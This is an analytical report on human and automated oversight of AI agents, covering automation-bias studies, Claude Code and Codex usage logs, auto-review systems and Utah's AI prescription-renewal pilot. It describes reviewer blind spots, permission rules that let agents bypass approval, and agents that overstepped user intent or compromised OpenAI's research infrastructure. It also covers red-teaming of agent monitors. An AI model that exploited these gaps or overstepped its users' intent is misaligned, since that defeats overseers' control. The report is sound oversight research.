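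The update also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, but it fits the rest of the evidence. The people who did at least as well as the AI, such as the best radiologists and the people identifying birds, mostly had expertise it lacked.

### From an eleven-minute task to a working year

Many of these participants had little reason to care about the outcome. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this inflates automation bias. Several of the studies it reviewed found the bias in online workers judging unfamiliar matters, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The studies found much weaker bias or none when experts did tasks from their own field.

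Artificially common errors distort results in the other direction. Researchers need enough errors to measure, so they include far more than a working system would produce, which gives reviewers more reason to stay suspicious. Dratsch's system was wrong in 30 percent of the test cases. In a more realistic trial, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3 percent. By the trial's strict definition, adopting a wrong prediction made pathologists less accurate in only 12 readings, a tenth of the wrong predictions and a far milder effect than Dratsch found. The two distortions may partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much, so a bank or hospital cannot simply apply a detection rate from one of these experiments to its own staff.

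Short sessions also miss changes that happen over weeks. Yan's participants finished in about 11 minutes, which was too short for them to learn the assistant's habits, lose skills through disuse, or recover overnight from a tiring day. Attention also seems to decline over longer periods. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points with experience among people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in real projects.

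The experiments cover only some of the five measures of control. They provide detection rates, some override rates and a few figures for the time spent per decision, but the researchers fixed in advance what share of the output people would see. None of the experiments measured how long people take to notice and stop a fault in a running system. Participants always had a decision to review, whereas the insurer's invoice fault could continue all night without anyone being asked to approve or refuse anything.

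## Usage records from deployed software agents

Company logs cover months of real work, a far longer period than any of these experiments. They record when an agent ran, what it asked permission to do and whether the user agreed. The fullest published records are about coding agents, chiefly Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, because software developers adopted agents before most other professions. Both companies report on their own products, so they have an interest in how the figures look.

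### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sources from late 2025 and early 2026. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. The sample spans thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't link one call to the next. The second is Claude Code, where the company can follow whole sessions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations, so they had Claude classify them.

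In Claude Code, a turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and the new users brought different work.

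Users also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action runs without manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to change the setting. Those who reached 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic also plotted each rate against experience separately, so the plots don't show whether the extra interruptions came in the sessions that ran without approval.

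Not every interruption means the user caught a mistake. In a sample of 500,000, users interrupted 32 percent of the time to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17 percent of the time because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some wanted to do the next step themselves.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it stopped more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, for 35 percent of its stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Only 11 percent were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Such questions help because nobody has to be watching when they arise, but they depend on the agent noticing its own uncertainty. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, Anthropic's models expressed no doubt about most of their wrong answers.

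Among the customers' agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none but almost never missed it where it existed. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

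Most of these actions carried little risk, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. At that rate, the hypothetical company's agents, which take 100,000 actions a day, would still take 800 irreversible ones daily.

### Running times and tested ability

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Anthropic acknowledges that the two numbers can't establish this, because the five hours is how long the tasks would take a person, while the 42 minutes is how long the model worked.

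The steady growth of the longest turns is better evidence for Anthropic's claim. If ability were the only limit, turns should have become much longer with each new model. Among the company's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But a 50 percent horizon means that the agent fails half the tasks of that length, so users may have good reason to give it less autonomy than the horizon suggests.

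Agents have since been working longer without interruption. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under its previous default, which required manual approval. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m., leaving three proposed code changes for review. Anthropic chose this customer for publicity, so the example is evidence that such runs happen, but not of how often they go well.

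Users have also begun running several agents at once. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, used automated classifiers to study Codex. More than 10 percent of users ran three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who delegated at least one task that would take a person over eight hours grew nearly tenfold. According to Buteau's summary of the study, about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran agents in parallel, while only 10.7 percent of OpenAI's staff ran one at a time and 28.6 percent ran five or more.

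On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee's agents ran for a combined 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, they ran for 71 hours, the equivalent of three agents running all day. OpenAI is unusual because its staff know the models well and can use them without limit. Johnston and colleagues present the company as a possible picture of the future and warn that it is not typical of organisations today.

### Standing permissions

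By August 2026, Anthropic had found that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of requests to run individual commands but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed. The company takes the high approval rate for commands as a sign that many users click through without reading. The rejection rate for plans suggests that users do not simply agree to whatever the agent proposes. Plans arrive less often than command requests, are written in ordinary language, and concern what users want done, which is a subject they know about.

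The two rates aren't directly comparable as measures of vigilance. Most commands are probably harmless, and people may reject a sound plan simply because they prefer a different design. The contrast supports focusing human review on plans, since people evidently do exercise judgment there, but it can't show how many dangerous plans they approve.

The 97 percent figure also excludes every action the agent could take without asking. As of June, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules are very broad. Permission to run any Python script, for example, allows almost anything, since a script can delete files or send data elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether.

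OpenAI found the same habit among its own employees, a sizable minority of whom allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed a command that launches another copy of Codex without its usual restrictions. In these cases the approval step was still in place, but the agent could bypass it.

### How an automated reviewer works

Developers have responded by having a second AI model approve actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in Codex. The working agent may read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands inside a sandbox, but it needs approval for anything else, such as contacting a website. These requests go to the user in manual mode. Auto-review sends them instead to a separate agent, which weighs the user's intentions, the security policy and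 the likely consequences. If the reviewer refuses, it gives a reason and the working agent can try a safer route. After repeated refusals, the system stops the run.

An illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI shows how few decisions this leaves for people.

| What happened | Actions out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the automated reviewer, which approved them | 713 |
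| Refused, after which the agent continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Refused, after which the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

In manual mode, all 720 requests to leave the sandbox would have interrupted someone. The invented company with 200 agents also escalates 7.2 percent of its actions, so the same proportions would reduce its daily requests from 7,200 to 30. One reviewer could then spend 16 minutes on each request in an eight-hour shift, compared with at most 36 seconds when three reviewers on duty around the clock handled all 7,200.

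The 30 would be an odd selection, however, because a refusal reaches a person when the agent can't find another way to continue, which has little to do with how dangerous the refused action was. If an agent attempted something alarming, accepted the refusal and carried on, its user might never hear about it unless someone read the log.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. At that rate it would stop nine of the company's ten dangerous requests a day, while people as inattentive as Anthropic's paid testers would stop one or two. The tenth would run without any person having seen it. If the reviewer refused 70 requests in all, 61 of them would be harmless, and refusing those does little harm as long as the agent finds a way to continue.

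OpenAI also reports that the reviewer approved 99.1 percent of real requests that people had already approved. Because people approve nearly everything, this figure measures how convenient the reviewer is for users.

Claude Code's auto mode similarly lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without review, and puts most other actions through a two-stage check, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The first stage is a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. The second stage, in which the model reasons through the case, runs only if the first flags the action. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 percent.

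The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the review, and hostile instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the reviewer. But the reviewer also can't check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a computing job by number, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

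To address the confused deputy problem, auto mode checks an orchestrator's instruction when it delegates work, before the sub-agent receives it. Checking it afterwards would be too late, because the instruction looks like an order from the user in the sub-agent's record.

Auto mode missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be about 9 to 30 percent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode's reviewer had identified the danger but read too much permission into something the user had said. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

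Anthropic later had the safety company Apollo Research attack the system, then strengthened it, cutting the miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who read every request carefully. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model that deliberately hid its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check. Better tuning may not remove these risks.

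### From option to default

By late April 2026, Auto-review sessions accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app within OpenAI. Anthropic uses auto mode as the default for all its internal work with Claude Code, and in August it extended that default to subscribers. Large organisations still had to switch auto mode on, but Anthropic planned to make it their default too after notifying their administrators. Some had adopted it before then, including the healthcare company Garner Health, which made it the default for all 550 employees.

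The default matters because many people never change it. The old default required new users to approve each command, whereas the new one delegates those decisions to a model unless the user chooses to take them back.

Some experienced users review the agent's actions themselves for particular kinds of work. Vorwerck interviewed an engineer at the payroll software company Gusto who approves each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens", he said. An engineer at Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding, often in three or four sessions at once, but checks anything Claude writes to colleagues about their code before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health has stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. Their practice is close to the rule in Singapore's framework, which reserves human approval for actions with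 high stakes or permanent effects.

Before auto mode existed, the Nuro engineer had built a system in which a small model approved routine actions, about 90 percent of the total, and sent anything sensitive to a person over office chat. Auto mode uses a model to judge the sensitive actions as well, and brings in a person mainly when the agent is stuck.

### Research agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. The company's chart, which Willison describes on his weblog, starts near zero in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) says a second report, in November, put the October figure at $2,400. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

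Each day, agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher. A researcher who spent eight hours only watching them would have about ten and a half seconds for each minute of agent work. More than two-thirds of researchers had, on average, at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of the day, so watching one meant ignoring others.

These agents still needed a lot of help. In October they completed, without human intervention, 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautions that researchers changed what they delegated over this period, so better task selection may explain part of the gain. The September report found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. So researchers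 were still correcting the work, even if they could not have followed most of it as it happened.

Agents' success varied widely by task. According to Udinmwen, they succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that serves models to users. An overall success rate would therefore be a poor guide to where a supervisor should look.

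OpenAI has also had to stop its agents. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. In August, further restrictions on its Astra-class models cut the computing power devoted to them by 59.2 percent in a week, but researchers made up about 85 percent of that drop by using other models. Restricting one class of models therefore did little to reduce the total activity that needed oversight.

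In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, a report for METR, Rein and Kaufman (2026) identified gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents as it stood on 21 July. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), OpenAI has since told METR that it fixed all the gaps affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not verified this. METR (2026) describes an exercise at Anthropic in March that also uncovered new weaknesses. People at both companies can now read so little of what agents do that they depend on these monitors for much of their control over the agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response.

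### Different oversight or less of it

Anthropic argues that oversight has changed form, and that people don't need to approve every action as long as they can see what the agent is doing and intervene when it matters. It says requiring approval at every step would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* uses "management by exception" for the most automated arrangement, in which an orchestrator works through a queue and people step in only when something fails. Managers supervise human staff in much the same way, and few people would say those managers lack control.

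The rejected plans, the rising interruptions, the engineers who go back to manual approval for live systems, and the experiment with paid testers all fit this account. If people catch about one dangerous command in seven when asked to approve each command, an institution that gives up those approvals loses much less control than the number of prompts removed suggests.

The opposing view is that oversight has shrunk and that its defenders are describing what is left in new terms. People see a smaller share of actions than they used to, and the share is lowest on complex tasks. An interruption rate of 9 percent per turn may overstate how closely users supervise, because a turn may contain dozens of actions and the user may be interrupting because the agent is slow. Management by exception also requires someone or something to recognise the exception. The agent that misread the insurer's invoices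 would have reported no failure, and an automated reviewer checking each payment against the user's instructions would probably have found nothing wrong.

The second view is plainly right that people see a smaller share of actions. Whether they have less control over outcomes is harder to say, because that depends on how well they used the approvals they gave up and how well they watch now. Those approvals seem to have been of little use for routine commands. The only evidence in the usage figures of how well people watch now is their interruptions, which show that some users are paying attention but not what they miss. The case that oversight has changed rather than decreased is therefore strongest for an engineer with a few sessions open and good tests to run, and weakest for agents left working overnight.

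### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has published a comparison of outcomes that could help settle the matter. The comparison covers Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

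Among flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The gap persisted at every level of severity the company tested. This evidence is more relevant than a staged test because it comes from real work. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed before any review.

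One difference between the groups is the work they do. If others behave like the engineer at Gusto, sessions on live systems, where a mistake can do more damage, will be concentrated in the manual group. Auto mode was still optional in those months, so the people who switched it on may also have been more skilled or more careful about their settings.

Another problem is that the percentages cover only sessions that the safety systems flagged. If each mode had a million sessions, and the systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode, serious harm would have occurred in 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged automatic ones, reversing the order. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions each group had or what share its systems flagged. Longer sessions would bias the comparison the other way, since an agent that takes more actions has more chances to do harm.

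It is also unclear how often users in the manual group approved commands by hand. About half of command-line users keep standing approval rules, so many harmful commands may have run without a prompt. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, so it could have produced better results for that reason alone, even if the reviewing model were no better than a person at spotting harmful commands. Assigning the modes at random and counting serious harm across all sessions would remove most of these doubts.

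### What company logs cannot see

A log records a click on "approve" but not whether the person read the command. It can also miss a review that takes place elsewhere. An agent that looks unsupervised in Anthropic's data may be writing drafts that an employee checks the next morning, and a developer may use another program to read every changed line. Logs can therefore overstate or understate oversight, and an institution can't infer its own level of control from a supplier's averages.

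The records also often don't show the consequences of an action. Anthropic can't tell whether a financial trade that Claude orders takes place or is part of a simulation, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were security tests. Someone who discovers a wrong payment a month later won't normally report it to the company that made the model. The records therefore contain useful information on how many actions people see and how often they reject them, but almost nothing on how often people detect faults in ordinary use or how long a fault runs before anyone notices.

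The records are also concentrated in software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. No other field accounted for more than a few percent. Developers can run a program to see whether it works and can usually restore an earlier version. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output may take far more effort in law, medicine or finance. Users in those fields might be slower to stop requiring approvals, or might stop with fewer ways to catch and undo mistakes.

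Public code repositories provide evidence that doesn't depend on the companies. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 code changes that agents had written and projects had accepted between 7 May and 5 June 2026, all in repositories that belonged to an organisation or had attracted some public interest. A human reviewer other than the author appeared in the record for 55.7 percent of the changes.

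The proportion ranged from 87.5 percent for the coding tool Cursor to 33.3 percent for Claude Code, but the differences between products are uncertain because the 230 changes were spread over six agents. The data exclude private repositories, where companies keep most of their commercial code. A change that a developer read and accepted without leaving a formal review would also count as having no reviewer. For Codex, the median time from proposal to acceptance was 11 minutes, enough to read a small change but not a large one.

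## Medicine: trials, cohort studies and supervised pilots

Researchers can rarely tell from company logs whether an approval was a mistake. In medicine, mistakes often become apparent later, for example when a cancer that a radiologist missed causes symptoms. Researchers can therefore compare patient outcomes with full and reduced human review, and they have done so in a large randomised trial of breast screening.

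### One radiologist or two

In Sweden's screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading supported by AI. In the AI group, software estimated the risk of cancer on each scan, and the estimate determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also flagged suspicious findings. Reading work fell by 44 percent, according to Sánchez. That would mean about 1.1 readings per scan instead of two, which suggests that nearly nine in ten women had a single reader.

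| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are found between screening rounds. Some are tumours that the radiologists missed, so counting them provides an independent check on reviewers, which approval records do not. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening caught. For the AI group, it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5 percent. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists cleared. It was the same in both groups, so detecting more cancers did not raise the rate of false alarms.

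Sensitivity can also rise because screening finds more cancers that grow too slowly ever to harm the patient, which improves the figure without helping anyone. The trial did not measure this overdiagnosis, or deaths from breast cancer. Interval cancers are better evidence of benefit, but the difference was small. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with double reading, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading may have prevented about a third of interval cancers or added almost a fifth. At the upper limit, it would cause one extra interval cancer for about every 3,200 women screened, which was low enough to meet the trial's aim of showing that the new method was not meaningfully worse.

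The finding is compatible with the reader experiments, in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions and overlooked cancers that the AI had not flagged. Those experiments measured what people do when the AI is wrong, while the trial measured the result across all cases. The software may still have caused radiologists to miss some cancers that it did not flag, as long as it helped them find a larger number that they would otherwise have overlooked. Most experiments also make errors artificially common, which did not affect the trial's detection rates because it took place at the true frequency of the disease, fewer than ten cancers per 1,000 women.

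MASAI reduced human review, but at least one radiologist still read every scan, and the software decided only which scans warranted a second reading. The trial therefore does not support an insurer letting 95 percent of its claims through unread. It also changed both the number of readers and the help each reader received, so it does not show how single reading would have performed without the software's flags.

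### Beyond the screening room

Software has performed one narrow medical task without a specialist checking its results at the point of care. Sánchez describes a trial in which an autonomous system examined 900 people with diabetes for eye damage caused by the disease. It detected 87.2 percent of cases, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of people without the condition. These results met the targets that the researchers had agreed in advance for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In an arrangement like this, oversight comes mostly from limits set beforehand, such as which patients the system may examine and what it may look for.

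Doctors working with AI have done less well at open-ended diagnosis. In the only randomised trial that Sánchez found, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on written cases and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. GPT-4 is now old, so these scores are a poor guide to current models, but the trial is still evidence of how people use an AI that is more accurate than they are. The doctors failed to benefit from it, which fits the pooled experiments, where people often lowered the accuracy of an AI that was better than they were.

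A hospital can also keep using a poor model without noticing. Independent researchers tested a model already in use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that it would score a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Sánchez notes that a doctor at the bedside can recognise an obvious contradiction in one patient, but that routine use did not reveal the decline in the model's reliability across patients. Detecting such a decline requires someone to compare the scores with the outcomes of many patients, which is closer to an audit than to an approval.

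### Skills after AI becomes routine

Colonoscopy offers a test of Bainbridge's argument that people lose skills they no longer practise. Doctors use it to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of their work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI that marks possible growths on the screen raises this rate. In one randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, the rate was 54.8 percent with AI and 40.4 percent without it. In another, of 1,058 patients, it was 29.1 percent with AI and 20.3 percent without.

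A Polish study published in 2025 compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without this kind of AI help before and after it became routine. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. One explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the software's markings and searched less carefully without them.

The design can't establish this, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI. Other changes between the two periods, such as in workload, staff or patients, could have contributed. For instance, once AI is routine, the examinations still done without it may involve a different kind of patient. If doctors found adenomas in 35 percent of higher-risk patients and 20 percent of lower-risk ones, the share of higher-risk patients would have to fall from 56 to 16 percent to produce the whole decline. That would be a drastic change, but several smaller ones could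 add up to the same effect. Sánchez therefore classes the result as a signal from a design open to confounding.

Even if the decline is real, patients may be better off overall while the AI is running, since the gains in the two trials were larger than the loss in Poland. The loss matters when the system is down, when a doctor moves to a clinic without it, or when an institution counts on staff to notice growths the software misses. It could also distort later research, because if doctors who normally use AI have lost skill and perform badly without it, the technology will appear to add more than it would have added to their original ability. Sánchez recommends measuring clinicians both with and without assistance. The unassisted figure is more relevant for a hospital that names its doctors as the safeguard against AI errors, and the hospital can get it only by switching the AI off from time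 to time.

### Utah's staged release

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. State law normally reserves this task for licensed professionals, but Utah's regulatory sandbox programme lets the state suspend particular rules so that a company can test a technology. The patient pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), and chooses from a list of about 190 medicines.

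The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out each step of a renewal. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or the bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database, and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, new illnesses and any blood tests that are due. It then renews the medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. The contract bars it from starting a treatment, changing a dose or renewing a controlled substance. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that the renewal came from an AI and can send it back to a doctor.

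The agreement, which the parties signed in October 2025, relaxes human review in three phases.

| Phase | Cases covered | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after the system has issued it |
| Three | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as the company reviewing a 10 percent sample of cases, but the signed text requires review of every case.

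Only phase one is an approval gate. In phase two a doctor can still catch every error, but the patient may already have taken the medicine. In phase three most errors would pass without a doctor seeing them. The pilot received roughly 260 requests a month between January and September. If all of them led to renewals, the sample would cover 13 to 26 a month. If one renewal in 100 were unsafe, two or three unsafe renewals would occur each month, but doctors who never made a mistake would find one only about every four to eight months.

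### What the 250 counts

Published accounts differ on the length of phase one. The agreement and Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) both give it as a number of patients. But Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), a law firm's note from the month of the launch, describes a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class.

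The state has since changed the rule, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The pilot was originally to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office approves. The law firm's figure matches the current rule but not the agreement signed before the launch.

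If the 250 renewals had been counted across all medicines instead of within each group, renewals of common blood-pressure pills alone could have qualified the system to renew blood thinners that it had hardly handled. The agreement lists at least nine classes of medicine. If these are the groups, doctors must approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before all of them leave phase one. Even then, the evidence about each group will be modest, since 250 renewals without a serious error would still be compatible with a true serious-error rate of up to 1.2 percent.

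### The first results

In May the state released five months of data. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewal in about 72. The reviewing doctor agreed in about 65 of these and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other six or seven. The AI passed the remaining 28 or so to a doctor, and doctors thought this was right in about 19 cases and too cautious in about nine. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as saying that for a new system "overcaution is appropriate and welcome".

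In its publicity, the company has preferred a figure of 97 percent agreement, the share of the AI's recommended renewals that at least one of two doctors considered appropriate. The first doctor agreed with 91 percent, and the second reviewed the disputed 9 percent and sided with the AI in about two-thirds of them. Counting either doctor's approval makes sense if the first was too strict. It would be a poor rule for finding dangerous renewals, because a second doctor who misses a problem can overrule a first who spotted it.

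Neither figure shows what share of the AI's errors the reviewers would catch. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the record would look complete and the doctor would have little reason to object. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is reassuring about ordinary disagreement between doctors, but two doctors who both see an incomplete record can agree and be wrong. Planting errors, or giving a random sample of the patients a full consultation, would test the reviewers more directly.

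After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company had rated the risk in each disagreement as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who attacked the system found vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office also acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

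Later figures are less favorable. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September, according to Nonalgorithmic, which used data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's results for the state. In 13 of the renewals reviewed, both doctors disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. If those 13 were among the fewer than 600 requests that the AI completed, they made up more than 2 percent of them. That rate would not necessarily mean that patients were harmed, but it would be too high to ignore in a system meant to run without approval.

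Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now handles cautiously. Each such change makes the earlier reviews weaker evidence, because doctors checked the decisions of a more cautious version. The legal scholar Michelle Mello has warned of a related "scope creep", in which a vendor alters a tool after its adoption without the same scrutiny.

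### The medical board's objection

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that a renewal is also a chance to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects or new interactions. Patients who keep renewing without this review may stay on an unsuitable treatment for months or years.

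The next day, state officials refused to halt the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they replied that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. They invited the board to examine the data with them. This answers the demand for an immediate halt well, since the board could point to no renewal made without a doctor's approval. It does not answer the objection to phases two and three, in which a doctor reviews renewals afterwards or not at all. The American College of Physicians also opposed renewals without a doctor's review at the time of the decision.

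The state's stronger argument is about how renewals work without the AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) points out that covering doctors often approve renewals from a queue, with little individual review of recent tests. Utah pharmacists may already issue an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. Some patients have no regular doctor, and going without medicine is also dangerous. A fair test would therefore compare the AI with renewals as they actually happen. The pilot has no comparison group, whereas MASAI randomly assigned women to the old method or the new one.

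The same memorandum concedes that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which is all the pilot covers. A pharmacy database shows which medicines a patient collected, but not a decline in kidney function or a doctor's decision to stop a drug. Nonalgorithmic quotes Jaiswal and colleagues in JAMA Internal Medicine on this problem: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The office considered making access to medical records compulsory, but instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share them or accept a free video appointment, and record the reason if they declined. It argued that a strict requirement would exclude many of the people the service is supposed to help.

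The office's reasoning is not entirely consistent. It relied on the claim that the list of medicines already excluded those needing routine laboratory tests, but then proposed that Doctronic hold current test results before renewing certain blood thinners, and also proposed a blood panel for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone. These proposals suggest that the critics' objection to the list had some merit. The state has since removed from it flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, which is used for headaches.

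Responsibility for renewals is also hard to assign. Each one goes out under a human doctor's licence, but under the signed agreement the licensing division will not enforce its conduct rules against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber and relying on the AI, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed malpractice liability and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The May memorandum called for changes to both terms. The office's current guidance forbids companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to self-insure or buy malpractice cover.

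### After the October expansion

In July the company hoped to switch to fully automated renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), but the pilot was still in phase one seven months after its launch. The stricter count is one likely reason for the slow progress. Fewer than 600 completed renewals across nine groups of medicines would average fewer than 67 per group by September, far short of 250.

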